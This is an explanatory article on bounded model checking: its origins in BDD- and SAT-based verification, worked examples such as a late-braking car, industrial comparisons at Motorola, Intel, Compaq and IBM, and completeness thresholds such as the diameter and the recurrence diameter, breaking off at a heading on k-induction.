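# Bounded model checking of safety properties and its use on autonomous systems

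## Model checking and satisfiability before 1999

Bounded model checking is an automatic method for finding faults in the design of computer systems. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system, a description of the states it must never enter, and a maximum number of steps, k. A program then looks for a sequence of at most k steps that leads from a starting state to a forbidden one, and prints the sequence if it finds one. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced the method in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, which turned the search into a problem that a logic solver could handle. Chip makers adopted it within about three years. Engineers have since applied it to program code and, more recently, to robots and vehicles, including some steered by neural networks. Bounded model checking combines model checking, which began in the early 1980s, with the older problem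 of Boolean satisfiability.

### Transition systems, safety and liveness

Before model checking, verifying a program meant proving it correct by hand from axioms and rules of inference. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), that a short program might need a long proof. Large programs were impractical to verify this way. In 1981 Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, Sifakis in France published papers that replaced the proof with a search. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can visit every state the system can reach and test each one. If a property fails, the search can also produce a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the property. The first checker from Clarke's group did not print counterexamples. Michael Browne added them to another checker in 1984, and some engineers now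 use model checking only to find counterexamples.

Such a program searches a model called a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, and a transition relation. The relation contains every pair of states (s, t) such that t can follow s in one step.

Suppose two driverless shuttles, A and B, share a single-lane bridge. Two binary digits describe the system's state. The first is 1 when A is on the bridge, and the second is 1 when B is. The four possible states are 00, 10, 01 and 11, and the system starts in 00. From 00, either shuttle may drive onto the bridge, which leads to 10 or 01. From either of those states, the shuttle on the bridge drives off and the system returns to 00. Every state must have a successor, so 11 also leads to 00. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) uses the same four states and five transitions for two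 computer processes that compete for a shared resource.

A run is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the transition relation at every step. A state is reachable if some run leads to it. In the bridge model, state 11 is unreachable.

"The two shuttles are never on the bridge together" is a safety property because it rules out a bad state. A single finite run is enough to refute it. If a programming mistake added a transition from 10 to 11, letting B drive onto the bridge while A is still crossing, the run 00, 10, 11 would be a counterexample, and an engineer could find the mistake in its last step.

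"Shuttle B eventually crosses" is a liveness property, which requires that something good happen at some point. No finite run refutes it, since B might still drive on at the next step. The endless run 00, 10, 00, 10, ... does refute it, because A shuttles back and forth while B waits. Two states and an arrow from the second back to the first are enough to describe this infinite run. So the bridge model without the mistake is safe but still fails its liveness property.

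To state such requirements precisely, model checkers use temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had proposed for reasoning about programs that run without end. The formula G p, read "always p", holds on a run if p is true in every state of the run, and F p, read "eventually p", holds if p is true in at least one. If a means "A is on the bridge" and b means "B is on the bridge", the safety property is G ¬(a ∧ b) and the liveness property is F b. G p fails on a run exactly when F ¬p holds on it, so looking for a violation of a safety property means looking for a run that reaches a bad state.

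A model checker's verdict applies only to the model. The bridge model has no ice, failed sensor or third vehicle, so a verdict of "safe" does not cover them. How much that matters depends on where the model comes from. In his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Sifakis points out that engineers can generate exact finite models of digital circuits from the design itself. For software, they must first settle what the programming language means and then leave out detail. He wrote in 2009 that nobody knew how to build equally faithful models of hardware and software working together. The property can be wrong too. Biere and colleagues argue that there is no such thing as a correct system, because a checker can only compare a system with its specification, and no tool can determine whether the specification captures what its author meant.

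### State explosion and decision diagrams

Two binary digits give the bridge four states, and each further digit doubles that number, so n Boolean variables allow 2ⁿ states. An n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states but needs a number of gates only roughly proportional to n. Similarly, n parallel processes with m states each can have mⁿ states between them, so ten shuttles with five positions each have nearly ten million. Early model checkers listed reachable states one at a time and could handle a few million, which 22 bits are enough to produce. This growth in the number of states is called the state explosion problem. It is unavoidable in the worst case unless P and PSPACE, two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different, are the same.

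Many practical systems, however, are far from the worst case, and the first large advance came from representing sets of states as Boolean formulas instead of listing each state. The formula for a set is true for the states in it and false for all others. For example, ¬(a ∧ b) represents the three reachable states of the bridge. A short formula can represent a very large set. In a system with 100 variables, the formula "a is false" represents 2⁹⁹ states. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) used this idea to build a general method that could handle systems with more than 10²⁰ states.

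The formulas still needed a form that a computer could handle quickly. Model checkers used binary decision diagrams (BDDs), in the ordered version that Bryant presented in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* in 1986. Take the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ x₃. A decision tree for it tests x₁, then x₂, then x₃, and ends in eight leaves marked 0 or 1, with seven tests above them. Three rules shrink the tree. Merge all leaves with the same mark, which leaves two. Merge tests that ask about the same variable and lead to the same places. Delete any test whose two branches lead to the same place, because its answer makes no difference. Three tests and two leaves remain. (Real programs skip the full tree and combine small diagrams into larger ones.)

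Once the order of the variables is fixed, every Boolean function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. This makes it easy to compare two sets of states, which the search for bad states depends on. The search starts with the diagram for the initial states. In each round, the program adds all states reachable in one more step and checks whether any new state is bad. If a round adds nothing new, the diagram contains every reachable state and the property holds. For the bridge, the rounds give {00}, then {01, 10}, then nothing, and the search ends with a proof. Because the number of states is finite, the search must end unless it runs out of memory.

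The problem was memory use, which depended largely on the order of the variables. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, illustrates this with a function that is true when aᵢ and bᵢ are both true for at least one i from 1 to n. If the diagram tests the variables in pairs (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, ...), it has 2n tests. If it tests all the a's before any of the b's, it has 2(2ⁿ − 1), because each combination of the a's requires different tests on the b's and so needs its own branch. For n = 16, the first order gives 32 tests and the second gives 131,070.

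For some functions, every variable order gives a diagram of exponential size. Bryant had proved this for the middle bits of the product of two n-bit numbers. Lecture slides that share the survey's title, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, report 40,563,945 nodes for the diagrams of a 16-bit multiplier, and 2.86 times as many for each further bit. This limit mattered in practice because multipliers are ordinary parts of processors.

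Refinements eventually allowed BDD-based checking to handle systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states, which is about the number that 400 Boolean variables can produce. This fits the 1999 assessment by Biere and colleagues that model checkers with BDDs could usually handle systems with hundreds of state variables. For larger systems, the diagrams became too big for the computers of the day. Finding a good variable order took a long time or required manual work by an expert, and for many designs no good order existed.

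### Satisfiability

A BDD holds every solution of a formula at once. The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, asks for much less: is there at least one way to set the variables to true or false that makes the formula true? Solvers usually expect the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of variables, some of them negated, joined by "or", and every clause in the list has to hold. An example with three clauses is

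(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z).

Here a solver returns "satisfiable" and an assignment, say x false, y true, z true, which anyone can check by substitution. Adding a fourth clause, (¬y ∨ ¬z), makes the formula unsatisfiable. Whatever x is, one of the first two clauses forces y to be true. The third clause then requires z to be true, and the fourth requires it to be false. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which rules out all eight possible assignments, though it need not have tried each one. Some solvers use random local search and can only find satisfying assignments, so verification needs complete solvers, which can also prove that none exists.

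SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, so a fast method for every formula is very unlikely. Formulas from engineering are often easier than the theory suggests, however, and Marques-Silva and Malik (2018), in *Propositional SAT Solving*, date the decisive improvement in solvers to the mid-1990s, with the programs GRASP and relsat. These programs learn from failed attempts. Suppose the clauses include (¬p ∨ q), (¬p ∨ r ∨ s) and (¬q ∨ ¬s). The solver guesses that r is false, then guesses values for fifty unrelated variables, then tries p true. The first clause forces q to be true and the second forces s to be true, which violates the third. Older solvers would undo the latest guess and could run into the same conflict again after changing any of the fifty. A learning solver traces the conflict to its causes, p true and r false, and adds a new clause, (¬p ∨ r), that forbids the combination.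 It can then jump back over the fifty guesses to the point where r became false, and set p to false there. Each learned clause follows from the original ones, so the solver loses no solutions, and one clause can rule out a huge part of the search.

By 1999 SAT solvers could handle formulas with thousands of variables, and by 2003 hundreds of thousands. Biere and colleagues concede that these counts are not directly comparable with the hundreds of state variables in a BDD-based checker. A more telling difference is that on hard formulas, SAT solvers usually run out of time rather than memory, because they do not store a diagram of all solutions as BDD-based checkers do.

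A plain SAT solver handles only variables that are true or false. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handles numbers, arrays or the fixed-width integers of real machines, where adding 1 to the largest value gives 0. Suppose the requirements are "speed is above 12" and "speed is below 10, or the brake is on". In a common design, the SAT part first treats each comparison as a Boolean variable, ignoring the numbers, and may set both comparisons to true. An arithmetic procedure then finds that no number is above 12 and below 10, and returns a clause that forbids the pair. To meet the requirements, the SAT part must now set "the brake is on" to true. MathSAT, an early SMT solver, combined SAT with linear constraints over real numbers, and its developers soon used it on systems with clocks.

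### Plans as formulas

By then, researchers in artificial intelligence had used SAT solvers on questions about sequences of steps. A planning program is given an initial situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman showed how to write this problem as a formula for a plan of fixed length. The formula has a Boolean variable for each fact about the world and each action at every step. Its clauses describe the initial situation, tie each action to its effects one step later, and require the goal at the end. A satisfying assignment gives a plan. Kautz wrote in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* that the encoding began as a way to generate interesting SAT problems and did not look like a practical way to plan until 1996, when the program Satplan proved competitive with the planners of its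 day.

Replacing the goal with a bad state turns the same formula into a test of whether a system can violate a safety property in that number of steps. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of checking safety by SAT is implicit in Kautz and Selman's work. But a planner needs to find only one plan, while proving a system safe means showing that no run of any length reaches a bad state. A propositional formula can express that a bad state occurs at step 0, 1 or 2, but as Steffen (2021) explains in *SAT-based & bounded model checking*, covering every possible step would require an infinitely long formula, which propositional logic does not allow. Search with BDDs avoids this problem because it collects whole sets of states and can detect when a round adds nothing new. A SAT solver returns at most one assignment, so there are no sets to compare. Gunnar Stålmarck's company had been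 checking designs with a SAT solver since the early 1990s by using inductive invariants, conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves, but somebody typically had to find the right invariant by hand. In 1998 it was still an open question how far a SAT solver, deciding one finite formula at a time, could settle questions about runs of unlimited length without such help.

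## Searching for faults within a fixed number of steps

In 1999, Biere and colleagues fixed a number of steps, k, and used a SAT solver to check only whether some run of at most k steps breaks the property. If no such run existed, they raised k and checked again. Each check needs only a finite formula, much like the one Kautz and Selman used for plans, but the series of checks may never end.

### Unrolling a system into a formula

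Write s₀, s₁, ..., sₖ for the k + 1 states of a run. Each sᵢ stands for a list of Boolean variables, one for each bit of the state, and every step has its own list. Let I(s) be true if s is an initial state, T(s, t) if t can follow s in one step, and bad(s) if s is a forbidden state. The formula for a safety property and bound k is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ bad(s₁) ∨ ... ∨ bad(sₖ)).

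The part of the formula before the last bracket forces the values to form a run of the model, and the last bracket requires that run to contain a bad state. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some run reaches a bad state in at most k steps.

Writing out one copy of T for each step is known as unrolling. *SAT-Based Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides from TU Graz, shows how to unroll a circuit with memory by removing the memory and placing copies of what remains in a row, so that the outputs of each copy feed the inputs of the next. A solver then checks whether a wire that signals "bad" can ever carry a 1. Each extra step adds a copy, so the formula grows steadily with k, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster.

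### A car that brakes too late

A car approaches a stopped truck. The gap between them is d, and the car's speed v is the distance it covers in one step. Initially, d = 10 and v = 3. At each step the gap shrinks by v. If the gap at the start of the step is at most 4, the car also brakes, which lowers v by 1 but never below 0. A state is bad if d is 0 or less.

One unrolled step, from state 2 to state 3, looks like this:

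(d₃ = d₂ − v₂) ∧ (d₂ ≤ 4 → v₃ = max(v₂ − 1, 0)) ∧ (d₂ > 4 → v₃ = v₂).

An SMT solver accepts this arithmetic as it stands. A SAT solver needs it in bits. Two bits, v[1] and v[0], can hold the speeds 0 to 3, and five bits can hold gaps from −16 to 15. Braking then becomes v₃[1] = v₂[1] ∧ v₂[0] and v₃[0] = v₂[1] ∧ ¬v₂[0], which turns 3 into 2, 2 into 1, and both 1 and 0 into 0. Subtraction works column by column, with borrowing, as on paper. In the lowest column, d₃[0] is 1 if exactly one of d₂[0] and v₂[0] is 1. With p, q and r for these three bits, that rule takes four clauses:

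(¬p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q ∨ r) ∧ (p ∨ q ∨ ¬r).

The other columns need similar clauses and a few helper variables for the borrows. For k = 4, the formula covers five states of seven bits each, so it has 35 state variables plus the helpers.

The car has only one possible run:

| Step | Gap d | Speed v | During the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | no braking |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | no braking |
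| 2 | 4 | 3 | brakes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | brakes |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | (already bad) |

For k = 0, the formula requires d₀ to be both 10 and at most 0, so it is unsatisfiable. For k = 1, 2 and 3, the added copies of T force the next gaps to be 7, 4 and 1, none of which is bad. For k = 4, the last gap is −1, so the formula is satisfiable, and the solver's assignment is the run in the table. An engineer can see from this run that the car brakes too late. Stopping from speed 3 takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units of distance, and the car starts to brake with only 4 left. If it braked at a gap of 7 or less, the run would be (10,3), (7,3), (4,2), (2,1), (1,0), and the car would stop one unit short of the truck.

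A simple simulation would have found this crash as easily, because the car has one starting state and one possible move from each state. The solver becomes useful when there are many runs. Suppose the car may start at any gap from 8 to 15 and any speed from 0 to 3. In bits, this condition requires only that the sign bit of d₀ is 0 and the next bit is 1, so the formula gets shorter while the number of starting states rises from 1 to 32. The formula is now satisfiable at k = 3, for example through (8,3), (5,3), (2,3), (−1,2). Outside inputs are handled the same way. A circuit with 300 input wires can receive 2³⁰⁰ inputs at each step, and the formula covers them all by leaving 300 variables free.

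### What the solver's answers mean

When the solver returns "satisfiable", it also gives an assignment that describes a run of the model reaching a bad state. A result of "unsatisfiable" for bound k proves that no run from any initial state, whatever the inputs, reaches a bad state within k steps. The proof covers only those steps, so the faulty car passes the check at k = 3, one step before it hits the truck. If the solver runs out of time, the engineer has only the result for the last completed bound.

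The procedure starts at k = 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the program prints the run and stops. Otherwise it adds 1 to k and tries again. The first counterexample it finds is always a shortest one, because the formula for k − 1 was unsatisfiable, so no run reaches a bad state in fewer than k steps. Biere and colleagues counted this among the method's main advantages, since a short run is easier to understand. An engineer who starts at k = 10 loses this guarantee. With 32 starting states, the solver might return the crash from (10,3), which takes four steps, although other crashes take three.

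If the formula for k − 1 is unsatisfiable, the earlier states cannot be bad, so the last bracket can also shrink to bad(sₖ). Copty, Fix and colleagues (2001), in *Benefits of Bounded Model Checking at an Industrial Setting*, compared three versions of the formula on Intel's circuits: a fault anywhere up to step k, a fault at step k, and a fault at step k with no fault before it. On one circuit, the search for a fault anywhere up to step 41 timed out, while the search for a first fault at step 41 took 92 seconds. The faster check covers only faults that first occur at step k, so an engineer has to run it for every smaller bound too to match the full formula.

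If the model is safe, the answer is "unsatisfiable" at every bound, so the procedure keeps increasing k without end. The repaired car stays at (1,0) forever, but each formula covers only the steps up to its bound k and cannot show this. Every finite model has a bound large enough to prove safety, but that bound is often too large to check in practice.

### Liveness properties and loops

Liveness properties, which no finite run can refute, need an addition to the formula. Biere and colleagues explained this addition with a three-bit shift register that may start with any content. At each step x[0] takes the old value of x[1], x[1] takes the old value of x[2], and x[2] should become 0, so after three steps all three bits should be 0. The example contains a deliberate mistake that sets x[2] to 1 instead.

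The property F(x = 000) means that the register is eventually empty. A run violates it if the register is never empty. With k = 2, the solver considers three states. Requiring that none of them be 000 is not enough to establish a violation, because the correct register can also pass through three states that are not empty. Starting from 001, it goes to 010 and 100 and reaches 000 only at the next step. Without a further condition, the solver would report a violation in a circuit that has none.

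The missing condition is a loop. The formula must also require a transition from the last state, s₂, back to s₀, s₁ or s₂ itself:

T(s₂, s₀) ∨ T(s₂, s₁) ∨ T(s₂, s₂).

The three states then describe an infinite run, like the loop in which shuttle B waits forever. In the correct register, any run of three non-empty states ends in 100, whose only successor is 000, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In the faulty register, 111 is followed by 111, so setting all nine variables to 1 satisfies the formula. (A bound of 0 would already do, since the loop has only one state.)

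Biere and colleagues generalized this idea in the bounded semantics, which defines when the first k + 1 states of a run satisfy a temporal formula. If the last state has a transition back to an earlier state or to itself, those states describe an infinite run, and the formula keeps its ordinary meaning. Without such a transition, F p counts as true when p holds in at least one of the k + 1 states, but G p counts as false even if p holds in all of them, because p might fail at the next step.

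Any formula that the bounded semantics accepts on a run is true of the full infinite run, and if the model has a violating run, some finite k is large enough to show one. However, "p never happens" (¬F p) and "not-p always holds" (G ¬p), which ordinarily mean the same, can differ under the bounded semantics. On a run without a loop where p has not yet happened, F p is false, so ¬F p is true, but G ¬p is false. The method therefore first rewrites the property so that "not" appears only directly before basic statements such as "the register is empty".

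For a safety property, the formula needs no loop condition, because a finite run is enough to break it.

Some loops are possible in the model but not in reality. In *Bounded Model Checking Using Satisfiability Solving*, Clarke, Biere and colleagues take a counter that should go through 00, 01, 10 and 11, and add a transition that lets it stay at 10. The property "the counter eventually reaches 11" then fails, because the counter can stay at 10 forever. An engineer may know that the real device always returns to 00 eventually. An assumption that something happens infinitely often is called a fairness constraint. To include this one, the formula requires 00 to occur somewhere on the loop. This rules out the loop at 10, so the counterexample disappears. If the assumption is wrong, however, the constraint can hide a real fault.

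### The 1999 experiments

Biere and colleagues wrote a program, BMC, that translated circuit models into formulas for two SAT solvers: SATO, which searched by guessing and backtracking, and PROVE, which used Stålmarck's method. They compared the results with those from two versions of SMV, a BDD-based model checker from Carnegie Mellon University. They tested circuits on which they knew BDDs did badly, so the results show what SAT could add but not how the two approaches compare on a typical circuit.

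One circuit tested was a multiplier for 16-bit numbers that adds up its result over several steps. The team checked, one output bit at a time, that its output matches that of a second multiplier, which computes the product in a single step. Bit i is final after i + 1 steps, so a bounded check of that length is a full proof for that bit. The newer version of SMV needed more than a gigabyte of memory from bit 8 onward. PROVE finished all 16 bits in 1,066 seconds and never used more than 5 megabytes.

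Another was a barrel shifter, a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers by one place at each step. The team proved that every rotation preserves a certain relation between these registers and a second set. The newer SMV ran out of memory at seven registers, while PROVE handled ten in 55 seconds. Running time depended heavily on the solver, however, and with nine registers PROVE took 16 seconds while SATO had not finished after 21 hours.

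The last circuit lets several users share a resource, with one cell of 18 gates for each user. The team checked the liveness property that every request for the resource eventually succeeds. It holds only if no gate delays forever, so the model had one fairness constraint for each gate. For the correct circuit, the team had no bound that would complete the proof, and they showed only that there were no counterexamples at k = 5 and k = 10. SMV attempted the full proof, so its times on the correct circuit cannot be compared with theirs. The team then removed several fairness constraints to create a fault. Both SAT solvers found a short looping run almost at once, even with 15 cells.

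The table gives the largest version of each problem that the newer SMV completed, leaving out the correct version of the shared-resource circuit. Times of 0 are rounded.

| Problem | Newer SMV (BDDs) | SATO | PROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, output bit 7 | 1,741 s, 492 MB | 209 s, under 1 MB | 7 s, 3 MB |
| Barrel shifter, 6 registers | 509 s, 447 MB | 364 s, 4 MB | 2 s, 3 MB |
| Faulty shared-resource circuit, 15 cells | 1,429 s, 702 MB | 0 s, 2 MB | 1 s, 3 MB |

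The difference in memory is larger and more consistent than the difference in time, as expected from solvers that do not store a diagram of all solutions.

### The PowerPC study at Motorola

These were textbook circuits, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial design. Later in 1999, Biere, Clarke and colleagues tried it on five blocks of a processor that Motorola was developing in Austin, Texas, and reported the results in *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking*. Each block had 209 to 371 latches (one-bit memory elements) and about 200 to 480 inputs. Motorola's designers had written assertions, which are conditions that should always hold, into their simulation model, and the team checked 20 of them.

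They first shortened the formulas. A standard reduction removes every variable that can never influence the property, and the team also removed variables that cannot influence it within the k steps being checked. Suppose five bits stand in a row, each takes its left neighbor's value at every step, and the question is whether bit 4 can be 0 at step 3. The answer depends only on bit 3 at step 2, bit 2 at step 1 and bit 1 at step 0, so the formula can leave out the rest. At k = 5, the standard reduction cut the average formula from about 61,000 clauses to 32,000, and the new one cut it to 27,000. By k = 20 the extra gain was only about 4 percent, because almost every variable can influence the property over a longer run.

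SMV ran for up to an hour on each of the 20 assertions and finished only one, on a part of a block with just 23 latches. The SAT solvers had 15 minutes per run. They found counterexamples to 12 assertions, all at k = 2 or less and each in under a second. Four more assertions were true in general, either because no combination of values could make them false or because they were inductive invariants. The solvers left the last four undecided, having ruled out faults up to steps 4, 4, 5 and 10 before reaching the time limit.

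On inspection, however, all 12 counterexamples seem to have been false alarms. The team had left the inputs of each block completely free, and the solver chose some combinations that the rest of the processor would never produce. They had no environment model (a description of how the world outside the checked system may behave). An assertion that holds for all inputs also holds for the real ones, but a counterexample may depend on inputs that never occur. Biere and colleagues proposed adding a condition on the inputs at every step, and then checking that the neighboring blocks guarantee it. Engineers who do this have to watch for circular arguments, in which the guarantees of two blocks depend on each other.

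In their later tutorial, Clarke and colleagues cautioned that SMV might have completed many of the study's checks with accurate input conditions or a simplified circuit, and that random simulation would probably have found the short counterexamples quickly too. They expected a limit of 5 to 10 steps on large designs when little time was available for each check. The study showed that the method could process formulas from a commercial chip within minutes, but it was still unclear whether the method could find real faults in one.

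### Comparisons at IBM, Intel and Compaq

In *Finding Bugs in an Alpha Microprocessor Using Satisfiability Solvers*, Bjesse, Leonard and Mokkedem (2001) objected that the false alarms at Motorola were a poor guide to real faults, which usually lie much deeper. They worked on a part of Compaq's next Alpha processor that collects requests to write to memory and merges those with the same address. It had about 14,400 latches, far too many for any model checker they had. They reduced it to about 600, partly by shortcuts they knew to be formally incorrect, and wrote small state machines to exclude impossible inputs. As a result, a passed check was weak evidence that the design was correct, and a counterexample could come from a badly written property, an input that could not occur, or a real fault.

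All the reported faults were real. They occurred 25 to 144 clock cycles from the start, in areas that simulation had already explored well. SMV took more than 17 hours to find the fault at 25 cycles, while bounded model checking took 85 seconds on a slower computer. For the fault at 144 cycles, SMV took about 12 hours and bounded model checking about 3 hours. This is better evidence than the Motorola study because it concerns real faults, but it comes from a single component and from people who were looking for faults rather than proofs.

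Earlier comparisons had set a bounded SAT search against an unbounded BDD search, so the bound might have explained SAT's lead. To test this, Copty and colleagues at Intel added bounded modes to Forecast, the company's BDD-based checker. With automatic settings, these modes timed out more often than the unbounded one, so the bound alone did not explain the lead. Forecast's need for expert tuning explained more of it. On one circuit with a fault at step 11, Thunder, their SAT-based checker, took 2 seconds with its standard settings. Forecast took 6,189 seconds with its own standard settings, but 1 second after an expert had tuned it.

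Over all 17 circuits, Thunder clearly beat the untuned Forecast and did about as well as the tuned one. It failed on three circuits that the tuned Forecast could solve, at bounds of 40 to 60 steps. But it needed no tuning, and it could check some designs with thousands of latches and inputs that engineers would have had to reduce by hand for Forecast. In their 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues report only the results for standard settings and mention the effect of tuning in a footnote, which makes SAT's lead look larger than Intel's engineers found it to be.

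The survey also reports an IBM comparison on 13 hardware designs with known faults, 5 to 38 steps deep. IBM's BDD-based checker solved ten of them in at least one of two configurations. The SAT solver GRASP solved eight, or ten after special tuning. Chaff, a SAT solver released in 2001, solved all 13 without tuning, taking at most 381 seconds on each. Bounded model checking itself had not changed between GRASP and Chaff, so its users benefited from better solvers without further work.

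According to Biere and colleagues, SAT's advantage shrank for deeper faults, and at the time the method usually could not get past about 80 cycles. Many companies ran SAT-based and BDD-based checkers side by side, or used the SAT-based one for shallow faults and then tried to prove the property with BDDs. *An Experience of Complex Design Validation* describes several faults in Intel processor modules that weeks of simulation had missed and that lay too deep for bounded model checking. Engineers found them by combining simulation with formal search.

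In 2018, the inventors of bounded model checking received an award from the Computer Aided Verification conference crediting them with extending the reach of model checkers by orders of magnitude, according to slides from TU Graz. Yet *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (Menezes, Manino et al., 2024) still lists incompleteness among the method's main limitations, because a search that finds no fault up to step k does not rule out one at step k + 1.

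## How many steps are enough, and proof by k-induction

In *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking*, Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues call a passed check inconclusive because a fault may lie just beyond the bound k. An engineer can turn the check into a proof by showing that runs longer than k reach no new states. If that would take too large a k, the engineer may still be able to show that a bad state never follows k safe states in a row.

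### Diameter and radius

The repaired car, which brakes at a gap of 7 or less, has only one run:

(10,3), (7,3), (4,2), (2,1), (1,0), (1,0), ...

Nothing changes after step 4, so these five states are all the car can ever reach, and none of them is bad. A bounded check to k = 4 therefore proves that the car never hits the truck. Researchers call a bound a completeness threshold if finding no counterexample within it proves that none exists at any length.

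Most models have too many runs to list, so the threshold has to come from a general measure of the model. The distance from one state to another is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. The radius of a model is the largest distance of any reachable state from its nearest initial state. Any reachable bad state lies within the radius, so the radius is a completeness threshold for safety properties. It is 4 for the repaired car and 1 for the bridge with two shuttles, where 10 and 01 are both one step from 00. The radius is also the number of rounds in which a search with BDDs finds new states.

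The diameter is the largest distance from any state to a state reachable from it. For the bridge it is 2, because getting from 10 to 01 takes two steps. The diameter is never smaller than the radius, so it is also a safe threshold. Biere and colleagues proposed this threshold in their 1999 paper.

For a given property, a smaller threshold may exist. The smallest is 0 if the model is safe, and the length of the shortest counterexample if it is unsafe. Anyone who knew this number could settle the property with a single check, so, as Kroening and colleagues point out, finding it is at least as hard as the original problem. The radius and the diameter depend only on the model, so an engineer who knows either one can use it for every safety property of the form "no bad state is ever reached".

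### Why SAT solvers use the recurrence diameter

To confirm that the radius is at most r, an engineer has to show that every state reachable in r + 1 steps is also reachable in r steps or fewer. This is enough because the shortest run to any state farther away would pass through a state exactly r + 1 steps away. Formally, for every run s₀, ..., sᵣ₊₁ there must exist a run t₀, ..., tₙ, with n at most r, that ends in the same state.

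A SAT solver can prove a plain "for every" statement by searching for an exception and finding none. Here an exception is a run whose last state no shorter run reaches, so the solver would have to find a run and also rule out every shorter run to the same state. A plain SAT formula has no compact way to express that second condition. Formulas that mix "for every" and "there exists" are called quantified Boolean formulas. Deciding them is PSPACE-complete, which Katoen's *Symbolic Model Checking with SAT* (2019) describes as much harder than SAT. Biere and colleagues suspected that the diameter could not be expressed without such a formula, and they knew of no efficient way to decide one.

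They suggested a substitute, the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. If the path must also start in an initial state, its greatest length is the recurrence radius. To test whether r is large enough, the solver looks for a run of r + 1 steps in which all states differ:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ T(sᵣ, sᵣ₊₁) ∧ (sᵢ ≠ sⱼ for all i < j).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every run of r + 1 steps visits some state twice. Cutting out the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter run to the same final state. So every reachable state is reachable within r steps, and r is a completeness threshold. For the repaired car, the formula is unsatisfiable at r = 4, because step 5 returns to the state (1,0).

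The recurrence diameter can be far larger than the diameter. In a 20-bit register that loads a new value from its inputs at every step, any state can follow any other, so the diameter is 1. Yet a path can visit all 1,048,576 states before it has to repeat one, so the recurrence diameter is 1,048,575. An engineer who used the recurrence diameter as the bound would unroll the circuit more than a million times when one step is enough. Biere and colleagues used this fully connected case to illustrate how far the two can differ.

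The formula also grows quickly, because it compares every pair of states. A run of 100 steps has 101 states and 5,050 pairs. *Efficient Computation of Recurrence Diameters* (Kroening and Strichman, 2003) makes the formula smaller by using sorting networks, which are fixed arrangements of comparisons that put a list in order. Equal states are next to each other in a sorted list, so the formula only has to compare neighbors.

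Even so, each SAT test checks only one value of r. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that finding the recurrence diameter is NP-hard even when every state and transition is listed explicitly, where standard graph algorithms find the ordinary diameter quickly. When formulas describe the model, as they do in bounded model checking, the difficulty rises to NEXP-hard.

### Small and large thresholds

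Thresholds are much more useful for some systems than for others. In the 1999 experiments, the barrel shifter returned to its original contents after a full round of rotations, so its recurrence diameter was just the number of registers. For ten registers, PROVE established this in 1 second, a small fraction of the time it needed for the property itself. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports even smaller values for synchronous distributed algorithms, in which computers exchange messages in rounds and some of them may fail. The procedure it describes tries candidate diameters in turn and tests each with an SMT solver, using quantifiers to leave the number of computers open. The diameters were between 1 and 8, so a short bounded check covered runs of any length.

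A 64-bit counter that starts at 0 reaches its last value after 2⁶⁴ − 1 steps, and a solver that handled a billion steps per second would need almost 600 years to reach it. In general, a threshold can be exponential in the number of state bits, and a SAT solver may need time exponential in the length of the resulting formula. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues conclude in *Completeness and complexity of bounded model checking* that the standard method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, one exponential more than ordinary model checking for temporal logic.

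For liveness properties, the diameter may be too small a bound. A counterexample to "shuttle B eventually crosses" is a run that ends in a loop and avoids every state in which B is on the bridge, which may require a path longer than the diameter. The shortest counterexample visits no state twice before the loop closes, so the recurrence diameter is a threshold.

For more complicated temporal formulas, model checkers build an automaton that accepts runs violating the property, then search for a path through the model and the automaton together. Such a path may visit one state of the model several times, with the automaton in a different state each time, so it can be longer than the recurrence diameter. Kroening and colleagues found a large class of automata for which the shortest violating path is at most a fixed multiple of the recurrence diameter. In these automata, any two states that can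 reach each other also have direct transitions both ways, and each has a transition to itself. A violating path that stays too long among such states must revisit a state of the model. The steps between the two visits can then be removed, because the automaton can move directly to the state that follows them. Every formula whose only temporal operators are "always" and "eventually" has an automaton of this kind.

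Other formulas can require much longer runs. Kroening and colleagues describe models shaped like binary trees, with transitions up and down every branch. In a tree 20 levels deep, the longest path without repetition goes from one leaf up to the root and down to another leaf, which takes 40 steps. But a temporal formula can require a run that tours the whole tree, which takes about four million steps. Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the Magnitude of Completeness Thresholds in Bounded Model Checking*, later proved that, for specifications about finite runs, the threshold grows either linearly or exponentially in the recurrence diameter. Deciding which of the two applies is PSPACE-complete.

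### From induction to k-induction

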